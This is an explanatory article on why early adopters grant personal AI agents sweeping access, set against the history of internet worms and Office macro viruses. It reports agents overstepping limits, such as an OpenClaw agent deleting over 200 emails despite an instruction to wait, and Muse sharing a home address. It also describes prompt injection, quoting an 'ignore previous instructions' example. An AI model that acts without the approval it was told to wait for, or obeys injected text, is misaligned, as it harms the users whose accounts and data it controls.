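# Why early adopters give AI agents sweeping access despite expert warnings

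## What a personal agent is and what it is allowed to reach

A personal agent is software, built on a language model, that acts for one person through that person's accounts, files or devices. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. A chatbot such as the standard version of ChatGPT only writes text on a screen, and the user decides what to do with it. A personal agent can also send an email, move an appointment or pay a bill. Examples include OpenClaw, an open-source program released in November 2025 that runs on the user's own computer. Others include Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, both released to the public in autumn 2026.

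Before an agent can do any of this, its user has to make an access grant, a decision to let the agent read or act on an account, a file or a device. Security specialists advise people to keep these grants small. Joe Sullivan, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, tells early adopters to "start narrow" and to widen access only as the agent earns trust (The News International, *Your new AI agent wants your passwords, should you say yes?*, 2026). Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity expert, told CBS News that he would like the help but does not trust the commercial agents with email, bank details or health records (*Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*). Even OpenClaw's developers warn in their documentation that no setup is "perfectly secure" and recommend the smallest access that still works.

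Many people who know this advice grant far more access. brandon.wang's *A sane but extremely bull case on OpenClaw (Clawdbot)* describes one such user. The writer's agent can read text messages, including one-time login codes, log into the writer's bank, and access the writer's calendar, contacts and notes. The writer lists the risks accurately and concedes that the agent could in theory empty the bank account, so ignorance cannot explain a case like this one. The writer also takes precautions by running the agent on a separate computer, keeping it off social networks and requiring approval before it sends a text message. Hobbyists are not the only people who grant agents this kind of access. *Agentic Email* (2026), an essay on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, mentions "very senior and powerful people" who have connected agents to their mail.

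### The parts of an agent

An agent usually uses an existing model. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* describes the program around the model as a set of "hands" that can run commands and change files. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the agent's capabilities into planning, tool use and memory.

The agent plans in a loop. The program sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, each a single function such as "search email" or "create event". The model outputs a next step. The program carries out that step, adds the result to the text so far, and sends all of it back to the model for the next step. This repeats until the output marks the task as finished. The user doesn't have to be present or even start the process. For example, brandon.wang's agent checks for new text messages every 15 minutes.

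A tool that reaches a private account needs a credential, which may be a password or a token. A token is a string of characters that the email provider issues when the user clicks "Allow" and that the agent presents on each later visit. Either credential gives the agent standing access, which lasts until someone revokes it. OpenClaw keeps several kinds of credential in files on the user's disk. *1Password Lets AI Agents Log In Without Seeing Your Passwords* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a different arrangement, introduced by the password manager 1Password in October 2026, that hides the password from the agent when it logs in. This protects the password but does not limit what the agent can do once it has logged in.

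The model retains nothing from one session to the next, so the program writes notes to storage and adds the relevant ones to later requests. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) treats this lasting record of a user's preferences, habits and past work as the defining feature of a personal agent. In an example from *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), an email assistant finds a meeting invitation, retrieves a deadline's new date and the right recipient, both available only from memory, and drafts a message to that person.

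Users can also extend an agent with add-ons, which are instructions or code written by third parties. OpenClaw calls them "skills". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) compares a tool to a hammer, a skill to knowing how to frame a house, and the agent to the carpenter who chooses between skills. An add-on can use whatever access the agent already has, so a user who installs one is also trusting the stranger who wrote it. OpenClaw's developers therefore tell users to treat skill folders as trusted code.

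### One request, from instruction to action

Suppose a user who has connected an email account and a calendar types "sort out my inbox". A typical run might go as follows.

| Step | What the agent does | Access the step uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loads the request and saved notes about the user | Reading memory |
| 2 | Lists recent messages and opens them | Reading email, with a stored credential |
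| 3 | Sorts them into newsletters, bills and messages that need a reply | No further access; the model works on text it already has |
| 4 | Checks whether a proposed meeting time is free | Reading the calendar |
| 5 | Writes replies and leaves them as drafts | Creating drafts |
| 6 | Archives or deletes what seems unimportant | Changing the mailbox |
| 7 | Sends replies and accepts the meeting | Sending email, writing to the calendar |
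| 8 | Saves a note on how the user likes things done | Writing memory |

The four-word request leaves unclear how far down the table the agent should go, since "sort out" could mean labelling messages or deleting them. The access grant limits what the agent can do, and within that limit, the model's interpretation of the request determines what it does.

A designer could offer each of these permissions separately. *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents* (2026) uses a list with separate entries for reading the inbox, searching it, drafting a reply and sending one. Ordinary users are often asked to grant several permissions at once. Heaton (2026), in *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work*, describes a single consent screen where one click lets a new app read an employee's mail, see the calendar and open files. Many services send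 password-reset links to the inbox, as *Agentic Email* points out, so an agent with full control of the mailbox could also get into those accounts.

### Reading, acting and asking first

An agent has separate settings for what it can read, what it can do, and whether it must ask first. People who treat these as one setting are surprised by how the agent behaves.

Heaton describes how Shane Mac, the chief executive of a software company, gave an agent read-only access to personal bank accounts and asked for a monthly report. The agent posted the report, including the savings balance, in a channel on Slack, the company's workplace chat service, because the channel had nearly the same name as the private group Mac had intended. The agent stayed within its read-only limit and moved no money, but it could post to the company's Slack because Mac had connected Slack to another agent and all of Mac's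 agents shared their connections. An agent with read-only access to an account can therefore still expose its data through other permissions. In *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026), Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto points out that a user can withdraw access later but cannot take back data the agent has already seen.

A user can discard a bad draft and usually recover an archived message, but can't take back a sent email. An approval prompt, a request that the user confirm an action before the agent takes it, matters most for actions that nobody can undo. Many products let the user waive it. Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, chose "always allow" when connecting Muse to a Facebook Marketplace profile. Muse then agreed to a sale and gave Robb's home address to the buyer, who turned up at the house late at night. Grantham-Philips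 writes that Robb had assumed the agent would check before accepting an offer or sharing the address.

A user can also type an instruction telling the agent to wait for approval, but the agent may not follow it. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told an OpenClaw agent to suggest deletions and wait for a go-ahead. It instead deleted more than 200 emails, after working well on a test inbox for weeks, according to TechBriefly (2026). Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, attributes the failure to the size of the real inbox, which was too much for the typed safeguards, and mentions "compaction", the condensing or dropping of older conversation when the model runs out of room. A typed instruction is part of that conversation, so it can lose its effect. An approval prompt enforced by the surrounding program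 does not depend on the model's output in this way. As of May 2026, however, OpenClaw's default setting for a single trusted user was to run commands on the computer without an approval prompt, which its developers defended as a deliberate choice.

*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 73,093 Reddit posts about using OpenClaw, with a language model doing most of the work of labelling the posts. It distinguishes gates, which are limits the user sets once, from records, which the user can inspect afterwards, and requests, which interrupt the work until someone answers. Users were content with gates and records but objected to requests. They described what they cared about as satisfied in only 29.4 percent of posts mainly about the work of supervising the agent, compared with 67.7 percent of posts about how well it completed tasks.

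### Why more access makes an agent more useful

Removing any permission in the table above stops the run at that row and leaves the rest to the user. Broad access helps even more by letting the agent combine sources. To book a restaurant for two, brandon.wang's agent uses both partners' calendars, a login to the reservation site and the code that the site sends by text message, none of which would be enough alone. Krebs on Security (2026) observes that OpenClaw is most useful with complete access to its user's digital life. *Agentic Email* describes a safer design, in which the agent can read mail but has no internet connection and leaves its drafts in a text file, as "far less capable".

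This encourages users to keep granting more access. "Every new permission unlocked something useful," brandon.wang writes. In posts about what the agent could do on its own, Ma and colleagues likewise found that users kept widening its access and seldom took any back. That finding comes from a close reading of about 40 excerpts, so it shows a pattern among enthusiasts who post about their agents but doesn't show how common it is. Users don't always need to grant wider access to benefit, however. The same researchers found satisfied users whose agents worked within limits set beforehand, for instance on a rented server with none of the user's files. And brandon.wang, despite granting other permissions, withheld email access because existing email software already did the job. A permission's value depends on what the user would lack without it, but it carries risk even if it doesn't prove useful.

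### Prompt injection

Part of that risk comes from prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text it reads as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to judge whether CVs meet a job's requirements. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. The model may then recommend an interview because it treats that line as a command.

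Older software has had the same problem. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) traces many familiar security flaws to mixing data with commands. In SQL injection, for example, text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a command to the website's database. Programmers can prevent this because a database handles commands and data differently, and a properly written query treats the visitor's text as data whatever it contains.

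A language model has no such division. It receives the user's request, the developer's rules and the contents of an email as one sequence of text, and it computes what is likely to come next. Developers insert markers that label each passage as coming from the user or from an outside source, and they train models to give outside passages less authority. The labels influence the output but don't guarantee that the model will follow them. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) attributes successful attacks to the model misjudging a passage's role, and cites tests from 2025 in which persistent human attackers succeeded nearly every time against models with near-perfect scores on standard benchmarks. David C concludes that developers may never eliminate the problem and should limit the damage a confused model can do. Anyone who knows the user's email address can put text in front of a personal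 agent that reads the inbox, and the damage that could follow depends on which of the permissions in the table the agent has.

### Early adopters and four dates

The people who have granted agents this kind of access so far are early adopters. The American sociologist Everett Rogers used the term in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), which sorted people by when they take up a new thing relative to the average. The first 2.5 percent are innovators, the next 13.5 percent are early adopters, the early and late majorities are 34 percent each, and the last 16 percent are laggards. Rogers saw innovators as venturesome people who can absorb a loss. Early adopters have more standing among their neighbours, who look to them before deciding for themselves, so their habits tend to spread. In ordinary use, "early adopter" covers both groups and means anyone who takes up a technology well before most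 people do. This looser sense suits personal agents better, because Rogers's percentages require a final number of users, which nobody knows in December 2026.

People have adopted other technologies against advice, and four dates make those episodes comparable with the adoption of agents. The first public warning is the earliest open description of the particular weakness, not just general unease about the technology. Wide adoption is when the product becomes ordinary among its intended users. The first major incident is the first to cause serious harm well beyond a single user or a demonstration. The safer default setting arrives when the maker changes what the product does for people who never touch its settings. Comparing the first two dates shows whether users could have known of the danger, while the time between the last two is how long protection took once the harm was plain.

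SQL injection shows both the usefulness and the limits of the method. In David C's account, researchers described the flaw in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already relied on SQL databases, and better defaults made the flaw rare only after a decade of breaches. The account doesn't include a single first major incident, and choosing one would require a judgement about what counts as major. The selection of cases is also biased, because people remember the warnings that came true. The equivalent first date for prompt injection is 2022, when the term appeared. A safer default for agents may have to work differently from the one that ended most SQL injection. That default repaired the weakness itself, while one for agents would, on present knowledge, have to restrict what they can reach or do without asking.

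## Internet worms, 1988 to 2003

A worm is a program or text that causes copies of itself to spread from one system to the next. Robert T. Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, wrote the first worm to disrupt much of the internet and released it on the evening of 2 November 1988. The network then linked about 60,000 computers and mostly served researchers. By the next morning the worm was running at MIT, Berkeley, NASA's Ames Research Center and many other sites. It deleted nothing, but copies piled up on the same machines until some could do no other work.

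### What people already knew in 1988

Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, took part in the hunt for the worm. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) describes four weaknesses that let it into computers. Two were flaws in standard programs on the Unix operating system, one for delivering mail and one for looking up other users. The worm also guessed passwords and used lists of "trusted" machines whose users could log in without a password.

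Specialists already knew most of this. Experienced programmers knew that the kind of routine behind the lookup flaw was unsafe, but many kept using it. The mail flaw was in a testing option that many vendors and administrators left on because the program was hard to configure without it. Robert Morris and Ken Thompson had shown in 1979 that most of the Unix passwords they collected were easy to guess, and Morris returned to the subject with Fred Grampp in 1984. Morris was the father of the worm's author and, by 1988, chief scientist of the government's National Computer Security Center. Intruders had often got in through the trusted logins before, but people kept them for their "great convenience".

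A list of trusted machines is probably the closest thing in 1988 to an access grant. A user approved a machine once, it kept its access until someone removed it, and the user had less to type. One internet user told the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, that people disliked entering a password for a machine they trusted and didn't want to remember a different one for each computer. Some sites discouraged the lists for security reasons, but others used them anyway.

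GAO's *Computer Security* (1989) also explains why the network relied so heavily on trust. The network began in 1969 as a Defense Department experiment, and the department's research agency, DARPA, cared more about new technology than about running a service. DARPA left security to the sites that owned the computers, on the theory that they knew their own needs best. Nobody managed the network as a whole, and the people in charge of individual machines were often researchers who did the job part-time. These arrangements, which had suited a small community, stayed in place as the number of host computers listed in a network database grew from about 200 in 1982 to more than 60,000 by early 1989.

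### How many machines, and what followed

Nobody made an official count of the infected machines. The press reported 6,000, which apparently came from an estimate that the worm had reached 10 percent of MIT's computers. Someone then applied that percentage to the entire internet, although other sites had different proportions of vulnerable machines. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network put the total between 1,000 and 3,000. Spafford's 1991 paper gives a figure of less than 5 percent of machines, which would be under 3,000, but *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, Spafford's 2003 retrospective, cites estimates of 3,000 to 6,000. The Harvard researcher's estimate of the cost was even less precise, at between $100,000 and $10 million.

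Programmers at Berkeley had a partial fix for the mail program within twelve hours, but many sites had disconnected themselves for safety and could not receive it. Users did not know whom to tell about the worm. DARPA responded by founding the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University, with a staff of five and more than 100 specialists on call. GAO dates CERT's founding to mid-November 1988, whereas Spafford writes that a separate break-in on 29 November prompted it. CERT had no power to enforce its advice.

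As of June 1989, the federal government had not prosecuted anyone over a virus or worm, and GAO doubted that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 would apply to every such case. A federal court found Morris guilty under the act on 22 January 1990, the first conviction of its kind. His sentence was three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

### Code Red and Slammer

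In 1988, administrators had no fix for the two program flaws until the worm was already spreading. The two best-measured worms of the early 2000s, Code Red and Slammer, exploited flaws that Microsoft had already patched.

Microsoft (2001) published the fix for the flaw behind Code Red on 18 June 2001 and urged everyone running its web server software to install it immediately. (The main study of the outbreak gives 26 June, but the bulletin's revision history starts on the 18th.) An early version of the worm spread slowly from 12 July. *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and Brown, reports that a modified version infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours on 19 July, 31 days after the fix. At its peak, it infected more than 2,000 machines a minute. It stopped spreading at midnight, as programmed, then started again on 1 August and reached about 275,000 addresses within a day.

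The Slammer worm, which attacked Microsoft's database software, arrived on 25 January 2003, six months after Microsoft released a fix for the flaw it exploited. Microsoft and the flaw's discoverer had disclosed the flaw and the fix together, in what APNIC's *Slammer* (2023) calls a coordinated release. The notice, dated 24 July 2002, also went to a public mailing list on security flaws as *Microsoft Security Bulletin MS02-039* (Ahmad, 2002). Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, found that the worm infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Many sites began blocking its traffic within an hour, but by then it had few machines left to infect.

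The researchers recorded 74,856 infected addresses and treated this as a minimum, because a mistake in the worm's code hid some copies from their monitors. ESJ's *Killing Slammer Is Not Enough* (2003) reported that the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, counted more than 211,000 several days later. Such counts can also be too high. When Code Red returned in August 2001, researchers saw two million infected addresses over two weeks but never more than about 143,000 in any ten minutes, largely because many computers received a new address each time they connected.

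### The arithmetic of spread

A worm outbreak grows only if each infected system infects, on average, more than one other before someone cleans it or cuts it off. This average is called R. With an R of 2, ten infected systems lead to twenty more, then forty, then eighty, while with an R of 0.5 the same ten lead to five, then two or three, and the outbreak fades.

For a worm that picks its targets at random, R is roughly the product of three things:

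R = machines reached × share running the vulnerable program × share of those still unpatched

The table uses invented numbers to show what happens when a single machine starts an outbreak. It assumes that each infected machine reaches 20 others before its owner notices.

| Share running the program | Share of those unpatched | R | New infections in the third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 8 | 512 |
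| 50% | 40% | 4 | 64 |
| 12.5% | 80% | 2 | 8 |
| 12.5% | 30% | 0.75 | fewer than 1 |

The more machines run the same program, the more of their owners must install a fix to stop a worm from spreading. When half of all machines run the program, R falls below 1 only if more than 90 percent of their owners install the fix, compared with just over 60 percent when an eighth of machines run it. Late patching raises R because many machines remain unpatched in the weeks after the flaw is announced, when anyone who reads the announcement can learn where the weakness is. The same arithmetic would apply to text that copies itself from one personal agent to another.

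R falls during an outbreak. As infections accumulate, more of the worm's attempts land on machines it has already infected, so growth slows and the curve of total infections forms a stretched S. Code Red followed this curve closely. Slammer did too at first, until its own traffic clogged the networks it was spreading through.

R also does not measure how fast a worm spreads. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, estimated that each infected machine initially found about seven new victims a minute, so the infected population doubled about every 8.5 seconds. Code Red's infected population took about 37 minutes to double, although it probably infected more machines in the end.

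Differences among computers limited the spread of the Morris worm. A researcher at Berkeley estimated that about three-quarters of internet computers ran some form of Unix, but the worm could infect only two makes of machine. Computers at the University of Pennsylvania logged 210 attempted infections over twelve hours, and none succeeded. Even so, Spafford opposed deliberately splitting the network among incompatible systems. He argued that shared software had let experts across the country study the worm together and exchange repairs, and that a determined attacker would get through regardless.

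Slammer weakens the case for variety in a different way. Moore and colleagues calculated that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect a population of only 20,000 machines in under an hour. In the formula above, R can be high even when a small share of machines are vulnerable, if the worm reaches a very large number of them. Uncommon software lowers R, but by 2003 its users could no longer assume that a worm would not find them.

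### Why administrators did not act

Installing a fix took time and could cause new problems. Managers GAO interviewed in 1989 said that hours spent on maintenance came out of their research, that new versions sometimes contained new errors, and that a system without a maintenance contract could be expensive to update. Some sites did not know who managed their machines. One vendor needed about a dozen versions of each fix for its different computers and estimated that distributing a fix to thousands of users would cost millions of dollars.

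These complaints had hardly changed by 2003. Raleigh Burns, a hospital security administrator in Kentucky, told eWeek that keeping up with six fixes a day would be a full-time job for one employee, and that not every organisation had the staff or the budget for it. Critics also called Microsoft's original database fix confusing and hard to install. CRN's *Microsoft Failed To Patch Own Software Against Worm* reported that some of the company's own units had never installed the July fix. The Register published an internal memo, sent during the outbreak, announcing that the fix would go to all database servers outside the data centre within 60 minutes. Microsoft wrote the fix and knew what it was for, yet some of its units left it uninstalled for six months, so ignorance or laziness can't fully explain why others did the same.

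A careful administrator also had to fix every machine. In late 1988, intruders broke into several sites through a flaw in a file-transfer program that Berkeley had fixed in October. Mitre, a research company, had installed the fix on many of its computers but not on the one the intruders entered. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had fixed the machines it could and was waiting for a vendor to supply the fix for the rest.

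Some people may have thought that nobody would bother to attack them, though the evidence is indirect. GAO reported that managers at research sites were often not very concerned with security, but it based this on network users' remarks, which do not show what the managers themselves expected. Anyone who thought so was wrong about worms like Code Red and Slammer, which chose addresses at random and were therefore as likely to target an obscure office computer as a bank's.

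Others did not know that they had anything to protect. The number of machines spreading Code Red rose sharply at about eight in the morning, local time, and fell as people went home. Because public web servers normally stay on all night, Moore and colleagues suspected that many of the machines were office desktops whose users did not know they were running a web server. Windows 2000 Server installed one by default. Datamation noted in 2003 that many home users likewise had Microsoft's database software on their computers. A warning addressed to "all web server administrators" was unlikely to reach people who did not think of themselves as administrators.

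Owners who were warned often waited for an attack before patching. Each day, Moore and colleagues tested 10,000 of the 359,000 addresses that Code Red had infected on 19 July to see whether the machines had the fix. Between 24 and 31 July, despite heavy news coverage and predictions that the worm would return on 1 August, the number of patched machines grew by only about 1.5 percent a day. After the worm returned, the patched share rose from 32 to 64 percent. By 14 August it was about 66 percent in Britain and 13 percent in China, a gap that the researchers attributed partly to poor communication outside English-speaking countries. This is good evidence that an outbreak prompted more patching than a forecast of one, although it can't separate the effect of fear from that of pressure by internet providers, some of which notified infected customers or blocked their traffic.

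Delay in patching also did less harm to a machine's owner than to other people. An infected machine usually kept working while it attacked other people's computers. Restarting it removed the first Code Red worm, though the machine could be infected again. Slammer contained no code to damage anything, but its traffic caused cancelled flights, cash machine failures at Bank of America and trouble with the emergency service's data-entry terminals in Bellevue, Washington. Economists call such harm to others an externality. The term fits Slammer only in part, since many infected organisations also lost their own internet connections.

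Spafford objected to blaming the owners at all, and compared it to blaming an arson victim for not building a house of fireproof metal. Many sites in 1988 had bought complete systems that nobody on the staff could modify. The comparison is persuasive for the Morris worm because no fix for the program flaws existed beforehand. It is less persuasive for a company with a database administrator and six months' notice, and it leaves out the risk that one owner's infected machine can infect others.

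### The four dates

| | Morris worm | Code Red | Slammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First public warning | 1979 for guessable passwords, 1987 for trusted logins | 18 June 2001 | July 2002 |
| Wide adoption | By 1987, among researchers | Before the warning | Before the warning |
| First major incident | 2 November 1988 | 19 July 2001 | 25 January 2003 |
| Safer default setting | Protected password files standard by 2003; trusted logins still available | April 2003, when Windows Server 2003 stopped installing the web server by default | August 2004, when an update to Windows XP switched on its firewall by default |

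Users of trusted logins could have known of the danger before the 1988 worm. People who installed Microsoft's software could not have known of these particular flaws when they chose it, so they had to decide whether to repair software they already depended on. In that respect, personal agents are closer to the trusted logins, because the term "prompt injection" was three years old when OpenClaw appeared.

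Trusted logins also persisted the longest after the Morris worm. Fifteen years later, Spafford found the feature still available on many systems, switched on by users who did not understand the risk. Microsoft changed its default settings within two years of each outbreak, and those changes did not depend on anyone reading a security bulletin.

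## Macro viruses and the long wait for a safer default, 1995 to 2022

Microsoft was far slower to change a default setting in Office. After the Melissa virus of 1999, which spread through Word documents, the company took more than 23 years to stop users from running the programs in such files with a single click. Many offices relied on this risky feature every day.

### Programs inside documents

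A macro is a small program stored inside a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Early macros only played back recorded keystrokes, but by the mid-1990s Microsoft's Word and Excel came with full programming languages. Offices used macros to adapt the software to their own work. Ducklin (2022), in *At last! Office macros from the internet to be blocked by default*, gives the example of a macro that stops employees from printing confidential documents by mistake. Macros travelled with the file, so a colleague who received a document could use its macros without installing anything.

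Some macros ran automatically when a person opened or closed the file. The sender decided whether this would happen, and the recipient might not know that the file contained a macro. Computer users had learned to be careful with programs and to think of documents as harmless, because running a program and reading a document had been separate acts. Now opening a document could also run a stranger's program. *Winword Macro Viruses* (1996), from the US Department of Energy's computer security team, CIAC, told readers to treat documents like programs and scan each new one before opening it. Most people did not have that habit, and documents moved between machines much more often than programs did.

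### The warning of December 1994

Specialists had known for years that a macro could copy itself. According to Virus Bulletin (1999), a magazine about computer viruses, someone could have written such a macro for the spreadsheet program Lotus 1-2-3, but the program's macro language was so limited that the user would have seen the infection happen on the screen. Such viruses never became a problem.

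In early December 1994, a rumour spread that an email titled "Good Times" would infect the computer of anyone who opened it. Most experts scoffed, and the email was a hoax. But McNamara, in *Document Macro Viruses*, a paper dated that month, argued that the experts' reassurance was too broad, and included a harmless demonstration of a virus in a Word document. Antivirus programs did not look for such viruses, and McNamara thought malicious programmers would soon discover the method. McNamara proposed that software makers add a dialog, on by default, asking users whether to run an automatic macro. Users who disliked the dialog could switch it off.

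Virus Bulletin's *In the Beginning was the Word* (1996) describes a belief that viruses would die out as users gave up DOS, Microsoft's older operating system. But a macro virus could spread on any system that had a version of Word.

### Concept

Concept, the first macro virus to spread widely, appeared in the summer of 1995 and did little besides copy itself. A user caught it by opening an infected Word document. A box containing the digit 1 appeared, and from then on Word put a copy of the virus into every document the user saved with "Save As".

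Checking who had sent a file would not have protected users from the Concept macro virus, because it also came from established companies. According to *MS-Word Macro Viruses*, Microsoft accidentally shipped Concept to hundreds of computer manufacturers in August 1995, on a CD-ROM of compatibility tests for Windows 95. Virus Bulletin (1995) reported that Digital Equipment Corporation gave it to delegates at a Dublin conference in September, on a disk of papers about the company's product strategy. Michael Hebert, a Microsoft product manager, called the virus "a wake-up call" in The Christian Science Monitor's *New Kind of Virus Riles Fanfare for Windows 95*.

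By February 1996, CIAC knew of six macro viruses, two of which could destroy files. It complained that Microsoft's products ran automatic macros by default and made this behavior difficult to turn off. By 1998 there were more than 1,000 variants.

### Melissa and ILOVEYOU

Melissa began to spread on 26 March 1999, after David L. Smith, a New Jersey programmer, posted an infected Word document in an internet discussion group with a message promising passcodes for pornographic websites. When someone opened the document and allowed macros to run, Melissa emailed a copy to the first 50 entries in that person's Outlook address book. The email's subject line included the sender's name and described the message as important, and the text described the attachment as the document the recipient had asked for. CERT/CC (1999), the centre that DARPA founded after the Morris worm, noted that Melissa was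 not known to use any new flaw. It relied on recipients trusting the sender, who usually did not know that the message had gone out.

The arithmetic of worms applies here too. R is the number of recipients multiplied by the share who open the file and let the macro run. With 50 recipients, R exceeds 1 if more than one person in 50 does so. Even if 95 percent deleted the message, each infected computer would infect two or three others. Actual figures differed because one address book entry could be a mailing list with many members, while some recipients did not have Outlook or had already received a copy. But the calculation shows why a virus could spread quickly through offices where most people were careful.

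By Monday 29 March, Melissa had reached more than 100,000 computers at more than 300 organisations, and one site had received 32,000 copies within 45 minutes. The virus overloaded email servers and could sometimes send out a user's confidential documents. In GAO's *Information Security* (1999), Keith Rhodes warned Congress that the next virus would probably spread faster and do more damage.

ILOVEYOU fulfilled that forecast on 4 May 2000, as GAO (2000) later pointed out. The attachment was a script rather than a macro virus. A script is a small program that Windows runs when the user opens it, but this one's name made it look like a text file containing a love letter. The message again usually came from someone the recipient knew. ILOVEYOU sent itself to every entry in the address book, whereas Melissa had stopped at 50, and it also overwrote picture, video and music files. By that evening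 CERT/CC had received reports covering more than 420,000 computers. CERT/CC (2000) put the total at more than 500,000 by 8 May.

Official warnings about the ILOVEYOU virus came too late for many federal agencies. According to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2000), the FBI's National Infrastructure Protection Center heard about the virus at 5:45 in the morning and spent two hours trying to confirm the report. It had reason to check, because antivirus companies identified 20 to 30 new viruses a day and most were relatively harmless. Of the 20 federal agencies GAO asked, 12 first learned of ILOVEYOU from their own users. Some agencies blocked all email that mentioned the virus by name, which also blocked the messages telling them how to deal with it.

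Caution did protect some offices. The Department of Commerce, the Department of Justice and the Treasury's Bureau of the Public Debt received many copies of the ILOVEYOU email, but few of their employees opened the attachment, because they tended to distrust unexpected and unusual messages. It would be harder to train people to reject a document that a colleague says they requested, which is much less unusual than a love letter from a colleague.

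### How far to trust the damage figures

Estimates of how many computers Melissa infected differ by a factor of ten. CERT/CC counted only computers that organisations reported to it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Creator of "Melissa" Computer Virus Pleads Guilty to State and Federal Charges* (1999) gives a figure of more than one million personal computers.

The cost is even less certain. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Creator of Melissa Computer Virus Sentenced to 20 Months in Federal Prison* (2002) puts Melissa's cost at more than $80 million, a figure Smith accepted in a plea agreement, so it was never tested at trial. The Irish Times' *Creator of Melissa virus jailed for 20 months* puts it at $1.2 billion, about 15 times as much. Early estimates for ILOVEYOU ran from $100 million to more than $10 billion, and GAO told the Senate that it had no basis for judging them. Lost working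 time is hard to price, and companies seldom disclose all their losses.

Individual agencies' records are more useful. The Department of Labor spent more than 2,800 hours of employee and contractor time recovering from ILOVEYOU. The virus disrupted email in parts of the Department of Health and Human Services for as long as six days. The Veterans Health Administration received seven million ILOVEYOU messages, compared with 750,000 from Melissa. These records show that the disruption was serious and that ILOVEYOU was the larger outbreak, but they aren't enough to calculate the worldwide cost.

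### Twenty-five years of asking the user

Microsoft's first response to Concept was a free tool that users had to download, and it detected only Concept. A second version, available by February 1996, checked every Word document as it opened and told the user whether it contained a macro. Word 97 had a similar warning built in, close to what McNamara had proposed. The warning appeared for any document with a macro, so users had to guess whether the macro was harmless.

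After Melissa, Microsoft (1999) asked users to delete the message and directed them to instructions for setting macro protection. In May 1999, CERT/CC published blunter advice: "Disable macros by default."

Word 2000 had three security levels. The low setting ran every macro, the medium setting asked the user whether to run them, and the high setting ignored macros unless they carried a digital signature from a source the user had chosen to trust. A signature shows who published a macro and that nobody has altered it since. Under the high setting, users had to decide which publishers to trust instead of judging each file.

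Microsoft also made it harder for a macro to copy itself from one document to another. Ducklin credits this with helping to end macro viruses that spread by themselves, but criminals could still prepare a harmful document and email it to each victim. Later versions of Office kept macros off by default until the user clicked "Enable Content". Office trusted the file from then on, so one click worked much like a grant of standing access. Criminals began adding text to their documents that gave a believable reason to click, often with an arrow pointing to the button.

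Macro attacks increased again in the 2010s. Microsoft cited the trend when it gave administrators a setting in Office 2016 to block macros in files from the internet, but it left the setting off by default. Large companies had staff who could turn it on for everyone, while small businesses and home users mostly had to find it themselves. Kevin Beaumont, a former Microsoft security researcher, said in February 2022 that about a quarter of ransomware got into organisations through macros.

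Security companies had asked Microsoft for years to ship Office with macros turned off or left out. Ducklin, who wrote for one of them, Sophos, recalls that Microsoft always refused. Microsoft argued that customers and reviewers judge a product by what it does when they first use it, so Office would get a reputation for having no macros. This account comes from a critic who admits to simplifying the argument, but what happened in 2022 makes it believable.

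### The 2022 block and its reversal

In February 2022, Microsoft announced that Office would block macros in files from the internet. Windows already labelled many files that arrived as downloads or email attachments. As Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* explains, a user who opens a labelled file containing a macro now sees a banner with a "Learn More" button and no button to enable the macro. To run it, the user has to leave the document and change the file's properties. The block applied only to Office on Windows, and it exempted files in which a user had already enabled macros.

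Microsoft began a preview release in April and a wider one in June. About a month later it withdrew the change "based on feedback", and told customers only after the withdrawal had started. Many complaints came from organisations that shared files through cloud storage, according to *Office macro security* (Ducklin, 2022). Employees thought of those files as internal, but Office treated them as coming from the internet. The Stack's *Microsoft backtracks on change to block Office macros, despite security concerns* (2022) quotes one customer who predicted that small and medium-sized businesses would "implode" under the new rules because they had no team to manage them. Another, Vince Hardwick, was angry about the withdrawal because he had just paid for a certificate to sign macros so that they would keep working. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called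 the withdrawal "a terrible idea" and said that many attacks on civil society groups had used macros.

Microsoft announced on 20 July that it would resume the change, with clearer instructions for customers. The general release restarted on 27 July and reached the slowest update channel in January 2023.

The feedback would have been lopsided whether or not the block was a good idea, because customers whose macros stopped working knew immediately what had happened and whom to blame. People the block saved from opening a harmful file usually never found out, so they had nothing to write to Microsoft about.

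### What happened to the attacks

Proofpoint, an email security company, saw almost 700 malicious email campaigns in 2021 that used Office's main macro language and nearly as many that used an older kind of Excel macro, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2023). After a quarter-century of warnings, enough people still clicked that criminals found macros worth using.

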